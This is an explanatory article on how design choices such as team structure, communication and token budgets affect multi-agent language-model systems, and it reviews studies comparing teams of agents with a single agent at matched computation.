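# How Design Choices Shape the Performance of Multi-Agent Systems Built from Language Models

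## What is a multi-agent system made of language models, and what does its designer choose?

A multi-agent system built from language models is a group of AI programs, each running on a large language model, that work together on one task. People use such systems to write software, search the web, research companies and solve mathematical problems. The designer chooses how many programs take part, which programs direct others, and what they send each other. Researchers disagree about how much these choices matter and whether a group outperforms a single program given the same amount of computation.

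### Language models, tools and agents

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Its context window is the most text it can take in at once, counted in tokens. The instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the model's own earlier output must all fit within it. This limit was once a serious constraint. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024), which compares ways to make models reason, could not give the longer methods their full share of computation on LLaMA-2-70b-chat, an open model from Meta, because its window was only about 4,000 tokens.

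A language model on its own only produces text, and a tool call connects that text to something outside the model. The model writes a snippet in a fixed format, typically JSON (a standard notation for structured data), that names a tool, such as a web search, and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) count the ability to call tools as a key difference between agents and bare models in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*.

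An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reads its context, reasons, acts by calling a tool or sending a message, and reads what comes back. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines this loop formally. At step t, the agent has a history h, which begins with the task. It chooses an action α = π(h), where π stands for the language model's decision. The environment returns an observation o = E(α), and the pair (α, o) joins the history before the next step. For example, a coding agent might search for "pandas", read "Found 5 files", and choose its next action with both lines in its history. When the history outgrows the context window, the software running the agent shortens it, and the agent continues without the lost information.

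Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Some benchmarks consist of questions that a model can answer in one go, such as GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions). Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when it takes several dependent steps, hides some of the information until the agent looks for it, and forces the agent to change its plan along the way. They used six benchmarks of that sort:

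- Finance Agent: the work of a junior financial analyst
- BrowseComp-Plus: research across many websites
- Workbench: office chores such as email and calendars
- PlanCraft: crafting objects in the game Minecraft
- SWE-bench Verified: real faults in published software
- Terminal-Bench: jobs on a computer's command line

Most evaluations of teams had used the one-go kind of question, which Kim and colleagues consider a poor guide to agentic work.

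### A formal description, and a small team

Kim and colleagues describe any agent system as S = (A, E, C, Ω), where A is the set of agents, E is the environment they share, C is the set of communication links between them, and Ω (omega) is the orchestration rule. The orchestration rule determines how several outputs become one answer, whether an orchestrator may overrule an agent, whether memory lasts from one round to the next, and when the work stops. A system with one agent is a single-agent system, even if that agent calls many tools and criticises its own drafts, because all its reasoning runs through one loop with one history. A system with two or more agents is a multi-agent system, or team.

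In the runs that Kim and colleagues describe, a single agent asked how a merger will affect a company searches for news of the merger, looks up the company's filings and then follows one lead after another, with little breadth. A team splits the work. Here A has four members: one agent for news and regulation, one for company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one for the effect on operations, and an orchestrator, which hands out the parts and combines the results. E consists of the web, the filings database and the tools for searching them. C has three links, one from the orchestrator to each of the other agents. Under Ω, the orchestrator may send the agents out for up to five rounds before it writes the answer.

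Linking the same agents differently gives a different collaboration structure. Kim and colleagues compare four structures, each with three working agents. In the table, A, B and C are the working agents and O is an orchestrator.

| Structure | Who exchanges with whom | How one answer comes out | Limits that Kim and colleagues set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | A → aggregator, B → aggregator, C → aggregator | The aggregator joins the outputs together | No exchange between agents |
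| Centralised | O ↔ A, O ↔ B, O ↔ C | The orchestrator checks and combines | Up to 5 rounds, 3 steps per agent in each |
| Decentralised | A ↔ B, A ↔ C, B ↔ C | The agents debate towards a consensus | 3 rounds, 3 steps per agent in each |
| Hybrid | O ↔ A, O ↔ B, O ↔ C, plus some links among A, B and C | The orchestrator combines, after some exchange between peers | As centralised, plus short peer phases |

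In an independent team, the filings agent would never receive the news agent's finding that a regulator had objected to the merger. In a centralised team, it would receive the finding only if the orchestrator passed it on. In a decentralised team, it would read the finding directly, along with everything else the other agents wrote. The independent structure in this scheme is deliberately simple. Its aggregator neither compares the outputs nor takes a vote, so any gain can come only from working in parallel. Other researchers use "independent" for systems that do vote, which is a different and usually stronger design.

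Kim and colleagues also distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing who does what. An orchestrator coordinates by splitting the task and monitoring progress, while the messages carry findings. In a debate between equals, the two overlap because each message both reports something and steers the group.

### What the designer chooses

Structure is one of several decisions a designer makes. The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by which agents take part, whether they cooperate or compete, how they connect, what strategy they follow and how the whole system is coordinated. Someone building the merger team faces more concrete decisions.

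Each agent needs instructions, which may include a persona, text telling the agent that it is, for example, a cautious auditor or a specialist in competition law. The designer also sets the agent's proactivity, meaning how far it decides for itself when to act, speak, choose a role or stay out. The filings agent might wait for orders, or it might read the news agent's findings and volunteer to check a figure. The number of agents and the model behind each are further choices. Kim and colleagues' software lets a costly model orchestrate while cheaper ones search, or the reverse.

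The communication protocol specifies what agents send, to whom, when and in what format. The news agent could send a paragraph, a form with fixed fields or the full text of the articles it found. Finally, the team needs a stopping rule, such as a fixed number of rounds, agreement among the agents, or a decision by the orchestrator that the answer is good enough.

These choices interact. If every agent communicates with every other, n agents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so three agents form three pairs and ten form 45. Ten agents under an orchestrator need only ten links, but the orchestrator then has ten reports to read. Adding agents to a team of equals therefore changes its communication as well as its size, even in an experiment meant to vary only size.

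### Where the designs came from

The best-known early systems all date from 2023, and their builders modeled them on companies and discussions. In *CAMEL*, Li, Hammoud and colleagues cast two agents as a client and a contractor. In their running example, a person proposes a stock-trading program. One agent plays a stock trader and gives instructions one at a time, and the other plays a Python programmer and carries them out until the trader declares the job done. People write only the initial prompts, and then the agents prompt each other. The initial prompts contain many prohibitions, such as "Never flip roles!", because in early trials the agents swapped roles, repeated instructions back to each other and got stuck in endless message loops.

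*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a software company of agents built this way. Work passes through design, coding and testing, and each step within a phase is a chat between an instructor agent and an assistant agent that ends when they agree or reach a message limit. Later phases receive the solutions from earlier ones but not the conversations, partly because the models of the time could not fit the full record in their context. *Think-on-Process* (2024) lists the company's seven roles as three executives, a programmer, a reviewer, a designer and a tester. In an early experiment in proactivity, ChatDev's designers also encourage the assistant to ask for missing details before it answers.

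In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) criticized chat between agents for idle talk ("Hi, hello and how are you?") and for distorting messages over long chains of conversation, as in the game of telephone. Their system simulates a software company with five roles that communicate through documents. The product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a design, the project manager distributes the tasks, engineers write the code and a quality engineer writes the tests. Each agent publishes to a shared pool of messages, subscribes only to what its role needs, and starts work once the documents it depends on have arrived. An engineer runs the code and repairs it, with at most three retries.

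*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) presents a framework for building any such arrangement. An AutoGen agent is anything that can send and receive messages, whether it relies on a model, a tool or a person. The developer programs the pattern of conversation, in code or in plain language, and can add a manager that picks the next speaker in a group chat. Sander and colleagues still listed AutoGen and CAMEL among the widely used frameworks in June 2026.

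Multi-agent debate is modeled on a discussion rather than a firm. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, drew on Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which explains intelligence as the joint work of many simple parts. Several identical copies of one model, with no job titles or managers, answer a question separately. Each then reads the others' answers and writes a new one, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds. In one example, two agents count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent first answers 225, and the other gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first agent changes its answer to 560, still misreading the emeralds, and a round later to 595.

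### Sampling and voting

A language model can give different answers to the same question. At every step it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software can either take the most likely one or draw at random according to the probabilities. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this randomness to improve accuracy, a year before the first teams appeared. They had a model write out its reasoning on the same question many times, 40 in their main experiments, and kept only the most common final answer. In one example, two of three solutions to a word problem arrive at $18, so the method returns $18. With Google's PaLM-540B model, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent. It requires answers that can be matched against each other, so it suits arithmetic better than essays.

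Some papers call each sample from a model an agent, even though the samples never see one another. *More Agents Is All You Need* (2024) studies sampling and voting, and in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), the 25 "agents" are 25 separate calls to one model. Gains in these papers are evidence that repeated sampling helps, but they don't show whether agents benefit from working together.

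Taking a majority vote over repeated samples can raise or lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority of three independent samples is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. If the model is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.352, so voting makes matters worse. *PACE* (2026) states the general rule that voting helps on questions where a single sample is right more than half the time and hurts where it is right less than half the time. When there are many possible answers, the right answer only needs to be more common than any single wrong one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model that is right only 30 per cent of the time can therefore still win the vote if its mistakes are scattered over many different wrong answers.

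A model's average accuracy does not always show whether voting will help. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time on every two-answer question, a majority vote over three of its answers raises accuracy to 64.8 per cent. If it is right 90 per cent of the time on half the questions and 30 per cent on the rest, its average is still 60 per cent, but the same vote lowers accuracy to 59.4 per cent.

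All this assumes that the samples err independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *PACE* shows that K answers whose errors have correlation ρ are worth only K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, so nine answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 are worth three. The formula applies equally to debating agents, and it is the main theoretical reason for building a team whose members differ.

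### Matched budgets

Sampling and voting matters to the study of teams because it is the obvious alternative use of the same computation. Du and colleagues compared debate with a majority vote, but the vote had only three answers, while three agents debating for two rounds produce at least six. A matched budget removes that advantage by letting every system use the same amount of computation. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), for instance, compares three agents debating for three rounds with a vote over nine separate samples.

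Even that match depends on which tokens are counted. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, the debate and the nine samples generated almost equal numbers of tokens (a ratio of 1.06), but the debate used 3.4 times as many in total because its agents also read earlier messages. If every agent reads all messages from all earlier rounds, three agents over three rounds write nine messages and read 27. The total matters to a buyer who pays for each token read, while the number of generated tokens is more useful for judging how much new reasoning went into an answer.

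Studies differ in how they measure the computation each method uses. *Reasoning in Token Economies* counts input and output tokens together and caps every method at 20 queries or 10,000 tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) argues that methods under a shared cap can still use different amounts of computation. It measures how much a method actually used and compares it with repeated sampling at exactly that amount, which is the stricter test. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) counts only "thinking tokens", the intermediate reasoning, and leaves out prompts and final answers. That choice favours teams, if anything, because it doesn't count the tokens agents use to reread each other's messages.

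Kim and colleagues gave all their systems the same average budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent. They call these extra turns coordination overhead. They write that they also matched the maximum number of steps, but they list limits of 10 steps for the single agent, up to 27 for the three debaters together, and up to 45 for the three agents under an orchestrator. The systems are therefore matched on reasoning tokens, but not necessarily on running time or total cost.

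## Does a team of agents beat a single agent given the same budget?

A single agent usually answers questions about text at least as well as a team given the same number of thinking tokens. Teams tend to win when a task produces more material than one agent can handle in a single context, though in some well-known comparisons the teams also used several times as many tokens. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, makes the clearest theoretical case for the single agent.

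### Why messages cannot add information

Call the correct answer Y, and let C stand for everything in the single agent's context, including its own reasoning so far. An agent in a team works from messages M that other agents have written. Tran and Kiela assume that the team computes these messages from C, perhaps with some randomness, so that M = g(C). The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much a reader of C learns about Y. According to the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, no processing of C can increase what it reveals about Y:

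I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)

The limit on information also limits accuracy. An agent that holds C can apply g to get M, then use the best possible rule for guessing the answer from M, or a better rule if C allows one. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M alone. A team can match the single agent if its messages keep everything relevant to the answer, but it cannot do better.

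In the merger example, suppose the filings show that a regulator objected and later withdrew the objection, but the filings agent reports only the objection. The orchestrator can't recover the withdrawal from that report, however long it reasons, whereas a single agent with the filings in its context still has that information.

In an experiment in *PACE*, a team did much worse than a single agent when the evidence was split among its members. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to choose among four candidates. Every agent saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, plus two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. After debating, the agents chose correctly in 18.2 per cent of cases, which is worse than guessing. One copy that read all the evidence in a single pass chose correctly in 92.5 per cent. In 94 per cent of cases, at least one agent left out a criterion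 that it alone had received.

### Where the argument stops applying

The theorem applies to ideal predictors, which extract everything a context contains. Limited computing power can change the result, as Xu, Zhao and colleagues explain in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same information for a reader with unlimited computing power, but any real reader predicts far more from the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though it creates none in the classical sense. Similarly, another agent's summary of 400 pages of filings contains less information than the filings, but a model may be able to extract more from the summary.

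Tran and Kiela allow for this possibility by replacing C with a degraded version, the part of the context that the model effectively uses. The data processing inequality implies that the full context is at least as informative as the messages, but this need not hold for the degraded context. Tran and Kiela therefore predict that the single agent's lead will shrink as it uses its context less effectively, and that a well-designed team may overtake it.

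The assumption M = g(C) also fails when agents fetch information that was never in C. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) splits a planner's risk of error into V(H) + e(H), where H is the information it has so far, V(H) is the lowest risk achievable with that information, and e(H) is the extra risk from using it badly. In the paper's example, a service centre can handle eleven of twelve appointments itself and needs an outside provider for the last. A second agent that rechecks the schedule can reduce e(H), but only an agent that opens a provider's record can reduce V(H). The proof therefore doesn't hold when tools bring in new information, but this doesn't show that teams do better, because a single agent with the same tools could open the same record.

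The proof also does not account for the budget. The theorem ranks two readers by what they could learn, but does not establish what each would achieve with a given number of thinking tokens. *PACE* contains a related theorem, that discussion adds no information when all agents have received the same evidence, and states that this does not imply a ranking of debate and voting at equal tokens, which has to come from experiments.

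### Equal thinking tokens on multi-hop questions

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain. One such question asks for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* formed. Answering it means finding the band (Danko Jones), then the city (Toronto), then the castle (Casa Loma). They used two question sets, FRAMES and the four-hop part of MuSiQue, and models from three families: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 in its Flash and Pro versions. The single agent could spend the whole thinking budget in one call. Five team designs split the same budget among their working agents:

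- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, one agent takes each step and passes its result on, and an aggregator writes the answer.
- Subtasks: a planner sets independent subtasks, which agents solve in parallel.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all work on the full question.
- Debate: two agents answer, criticise each other and submit improved answers to a judge.
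- Ensemble: several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
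| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams outscore the single agent, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the budget is too small for useful reasoning in either design. Much of the lead also comes from Gemini, which can exceed its budget. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4 per cent as a sequential team and 36.8 per cent alone, but the team's reported thinking tokens were 281 and the single agent's were 84. On the two open models, which stayed within the budget, the sequential team's average lead was only about two points.

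At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the highest average accuracy. Its lead is largest, at three points, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens the roles team is within 0.3 points of it, but the two systems then share only a token limit and can use very different amounts. On FRAMES with Qwen3, for example, the single agent stopped after 1,307 thinking tokens on average and scored 26.3 per cent, while the roles team used 4,850 and scored 27.1 per cent.

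Results also varied between models in ways the averages don't show. With DeepSeek on MuSiQue at 5,000 tokens, the single agent scored 41.9 per cent and the best team 35.7. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions and budget, debate scored 47.0 and the single agent 41.9. Tran and Kiela closed most of that gap by prompting the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering, which raised its score to 45.5. A team can thus win because the single agent stops reasoning too soon, and a better prompt may fix that with less computation than adding a second agent.

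The error analysis suggests why the sequential team loses. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 and only the team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and things in its reasoning, which sometimes helped it find the right answer but more often led it away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply. The single agent also led on five Gemini models with unlimited thinking, by between 0.2 and 3.9 points. The lead was narrowest on the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, where the single agent scored 49.1 per cent and the team 48.9.

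Other studies mostly found similar results. *PACE* collected 474 comparisons from eight published studies, each between a team and either a single agent or repeated sampling under some shared limit. The team did no better in 74 per cent of them, and on average it scored 4.2 points lower. Where the limit covered a specific resource, such as thinking tokens, the average gap was 1.2 points. Most of the eight studies set out to test claims for teams sceptically, so these averages describe those studies rather than the whole field. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), which compared seven workflows on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, reports gains on some tasks and losses on others.

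### When one context becomes too long

To test the exception in their theory, Tran and Kiela damaged the reasoning Qwen3 wrote before answering, using MuSiQue and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Without damage, the single agent beat the sequential team by 26.0 to 22.9 per cent. It still led by 24.3 to 21.7 when 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced with random ones, but at 70 per cent the team led by 22.5 to 20.0. Masking tokens also reversed the order, but more weakly. At the heaviest level, deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not reverse it.

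This supports the direction of the prediction, but a model on a long job doesn't find 70 per cent of its notes turned into random words. Its history grows, and it gradually uses that history less well. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model this ordinary kind of decline. A task has L steps, and each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context. A team gives each step to a fresh agent, which reads a summary of s tokens instead of the full history. Suppose every extra token in the context raises the loss per step by λ, where loss is the negative logarithm of the chance that the step succeeds. At step t the fresh agent avoids a loss of λ(k(t − 1) − s), which is the attention tax. Each handover costs h, because a summary leaves things out, and this is the handoff tax. Adding up the steps, the team wins when

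L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

With the paper's illustrative values (k = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02), the right-hand side is 21.5, so a team outperforms a single agent at 22 steps or more. If longer contexts do no harm, λ is zero and the team never does better, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

Anchan and Sen compared a single agent with a chain of agents on ledgers, where an agent must keep a running balance and some entries refer back to earlier ones. Both systems used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. The single agent worked through the whole ledger, while each agent in the chain handled five transactions and passed a note to the next. Every step had the same token limit, and each system attempted 100 ledgers of each length.

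| Transactions | Single agent, final balance correct | Chain of agents, final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent with under 2,000 tokens in its context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. Length alone doesn't explain this, because in a separate test the same model solved arithmetic problems about equally well with or without 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose in front of them, although it often failed to put its answer in the required format. On the ledgers, unlike in the arithmetic test, every step depended on what came before it.

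The budgets were close to equal at 100 transactions, where both systems generated about 10,000 tokens per ledger. At 20 transactions the chain generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in its notes. The model predicted that the chain would start to win at a length of ten, but Anchan and Sen ran nothing shorter than 20, so they confirmed that the chain wins at the lengths they tested but did not observe the crossover. They also note that a single agent can remove finished work from its own context. That agent gets the benefit of a fresh start, along with the drawbacks of a handoff, without using other agents.

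*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect of the same kind. It gave models batches of 5 to 80 unrelated tasks, which involved finding medical abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating drug doses. A single agent received the whole batch at once. In the team, an orchestrator sent each task to its own worker, which had one tool. Averaged over four models, the team's accuracy fell from 90.6 per cent at five tasks to 65.3 at 80, and the single agent's fell from 73.1 to 16.6. With GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, the team scored 91.4 per cent at 80 tasks and the single agent 33.9.

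The single agent did worse than the team even though it used far more tokens, 3.9 million against 60,000 at 80 tasks with GPT-4.1-mini. The team took three times as long as the single agent at five tasks, but only a little over a third as long at 80. However, the tasks were unrelated, so an ordinary program could have called one agent 80 times with a clean context each time, which is nearly what the orchestrator did. Klang and colleagues did not run such a program as a baseline, so their result is strong evidence against putting 80 unrelated tasks into one context but weak evidence for collaboration. Two of the four models also often failed to return any valid answer for large batches, which makes their figures hard to compare.

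### Teams that win by spending more

The best-known case for teams is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes the research feature of its assistant, Claude. A lead agent plans the work and saves the plan outside its context, which the software cuts off at 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent decides whether to search further, and a last agent adds the citations. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal evaluation. In one example, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed.

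The 90.2 per cent gain mixes the effect of organisation with the effect of extra computation, because the team and the single agent did not have the same budget. Anthropic reports that its agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. Still, a single agent can't always use the extra tokens well, because they all have to pass through one context. For work that splits into many independent searches, a team may be the practical way to use a larger budget. Anthropic considers most coding a poor fit for teams because fewer of its parts can run in parallel.

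Anchan and Sen describe a comparison closer to equal spending, taken from an audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues. In this task, investors' transactions are buried in long tables of prices. GPT-5 scored 57.0 with repeated sampling and voting, and 96.5 with an expert-designed team that had separate agents for each investor, while the cost rose only from $478 to $555. Six automatically designed teams gained at most 6.6 points on the same task, at roughly two to five times the cost. With the expert's design, the older GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6. Splitting the work removed the difficulty of the long tables, but it couldn't help GPT-4o, which failed at the individual pieces.

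### Small teams against a large model

Money can also go into a larger model instead of more agents. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Every agent in the team was an 8B model. An orchestrator delegated to a web searcher, a programmer and a file reader, and kept structured notes instead of the full history. The single agents had the same tools and called them directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with extended thinking switched on for the orchestrator and the single agents.

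| Benchmark | 8B single agent | 8B team | 32B single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (searches, files and calculations) | 21.8 | 23.0 | 23.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 40.0 | 55.0 | 45.0 |
| MuSiQue (multi-hop questions) | 13.0 | 14.0 | 15.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, a small team beat a much larger single model on one benchmark of five, tied on one and trailed on three, although the conference abstract claims that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger single models. The team took 8.5 seconds per question, against 34.3 for the large model. Thinking by the orchestrator mattered most. Without it, the team scored 12.7 on GAIA. With it, the score stayed between 23.0 and 23.6 whether the subagents had 1.7,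 8 or 32 billion parameters.

The one clear win is on AIME, with 33 correct answers out of 60 against 27, but collaboration can't explain it. With thinking on, the orchestrator stopped calling its subagents and solved the problems alone. Removing the programmer raised the score from 55.0% to 60.0%, while removing the structured notes lowered it to 36.7%. The gain seems to come from how the orchestrator planned and kept notes, which a single agent could also do.

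## Which way of organising agents suits which task?

Teams do best on work that divides into parts agents can finish separately, such as researching a company from several sources. A single agent does best when each step depends on the one before. Most of the evidence comes from an experiment by Kim and colleagues that compared a single agent with independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. Their best-known conclusion is that adding agents rarely helps once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. This rule of thumb is fairly reliable for deciding against a team when a single agent does well, but much less reliable for deciding to build one when a single agent does poorly.

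### The experiment

Kim and colleagues ran 260 configurations, each combining one model, one structure and one benchmark. They used three models each from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4 and 3.7). In January 2026 they described the first 180 configurations, which covered all nine models in five structures on four benchmarks. They later added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then, so they ran only the other eight models on these two benchmarks, adding 80 configurations. Configurations on the first four benchmarks attempted 50 to 100 tasks each, while those on the two additions, which cost more to run, attempted only 20.

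All five structures had the same reasoning budget, task prompts and tools, so that differences in success would reflect organisation alone. However, *PACE* classes the budgets as only approximately matched. On average the centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent (46.3 per cent against 46.6), but it had less than a third as many successes per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens in total. A team's gain in this experiment can therefore include the benefit of extra reading and searching, as it did in Anthropic's research system. Kim and colleagues also did not tune the prompts for any model, so better prompts might change the results.

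### Results by task

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 34.9 | Centralised, 63.1 (+80.8%) | Independent, about 55 (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised, 34.7 (+9.2%) | Independent, about 21 (−35%) |
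| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised, 66.4 (+5.6%) | Independent, about 56 (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4 | Independent, 35.0 (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2 | Hybrid, 51.1 (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft) | 56.8 | Hybrid, 34.6 (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−70.0%) |

Kim and colleagues usually quote relative changes, which can make a small difference look large. The 9.2 per cent gain on web research is 2.9 percentage points, or about three more questions in a hundred. The gain on finance is 28.2 points and the worst loss on Minecraft is 39.8, both large by either measure. Averaged over all benchmarks and team structures, the relative change was −0.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 37.5 points. It is therefore almost impossible to predict whether a team will beat a single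 agent without knowing the task.

On finance, all four team structures beat the single agent by at least 20 points. The independent team's agents never exchange messages, yet that team achieved about seven-tenths of the centralised team's gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from three agents researching in parallel, and the orchestrator added roughly eight points more. On the other benchmarks, the independent team was usually the worst choice. It came first only on command-line tasks, where it beat the single agent by less than a point.

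No multi-agent structure outperformed a single agent on software engineering. Most teams did only slightly worse, but the loss can be much larger when agents divide up the coding. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Diyi Yang, the senior author of a study of paired agents, says the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they share the work.

Kim and colleagues also ran three newer models on the web research benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 45 per cent of the tasks alone and 48 per cent in its best team. The same comparison gave 36 and 50 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 34 and 48 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. All three models have the same score on the study's general ability index, so a model's general ability does not determine how much a team helps it. The centralised structure was best or tied for best for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as was the decentralised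 structure for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

### Why splitting helps one task and hurts another

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and Minecraft with records of individual runs. In PlanCraft, an agent has to make an object from materials it already has. A single agent asked for a diorite wall needs three steps:

1. It looks up the recipe, which is six pieces of diorite in a two-by-three pattern.
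2. It moves the diorite into the crafting grid.
3. It crafts the wall.

The centralised team gives one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The recipe lookup takes a single call, and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent does necessary work. The others still have to receive instructions and report back, which uses part of a fixed reasoning budget. Working in parallel doesn't help, because the wall can't be crafted until the recipe is known and the diorite is in place.

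The merger question from the finance benchmark is easier to divide. The single agent has to follow its leads one at a time, while the team's agents for regulation, filings and operations can all start at once because none needs another's result first.

This explanation fits the results, but it is unclear how much of the finance gain comes from parallel work and how much from extra searching. Testing a single agent with the centralised team's 45 steps, instead of 10, would help to separate the two, but Kim and colleagues did not report such a test.

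Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a complexity score between 0 and 1 and suggested that teams help below about 0.40. Finance (0.407) and Minecraft (0.419) have similar scores, yet teams gained heavily on finance and lost heavily on Minecraft. Web research scores 0.839, far above the suggested limit, but the decentralised team still gained a little. Kim and colleagues calibrated the score against the teams' results, so it would be weak evidence even if it fitted better. They conclude that dependence between steps matters more than complexity, and a builder has to judge that dependence from the task.

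### The 45 per cent threshold

The threshold comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results that predicts a system's success rate from properties of the model, task and structure. Kim and colleagues standardised the inputs, which means they measured each in standard deviations from its average. Write P for the single agent's success rate and N for the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. The two terms in the formula that they use to find the threshold are

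0.040 N − 0.236 (P × N) = (0.040 − 0.236 P) N

The bracket is positive when P is below 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17, so adding agents raises the predicted success rate; above that value, adding agents lowers it. The threshold is 0.17 standard deviations above the average single agent, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45 per cent. They explain that a strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, but a team still has the full overhead of coordinating.

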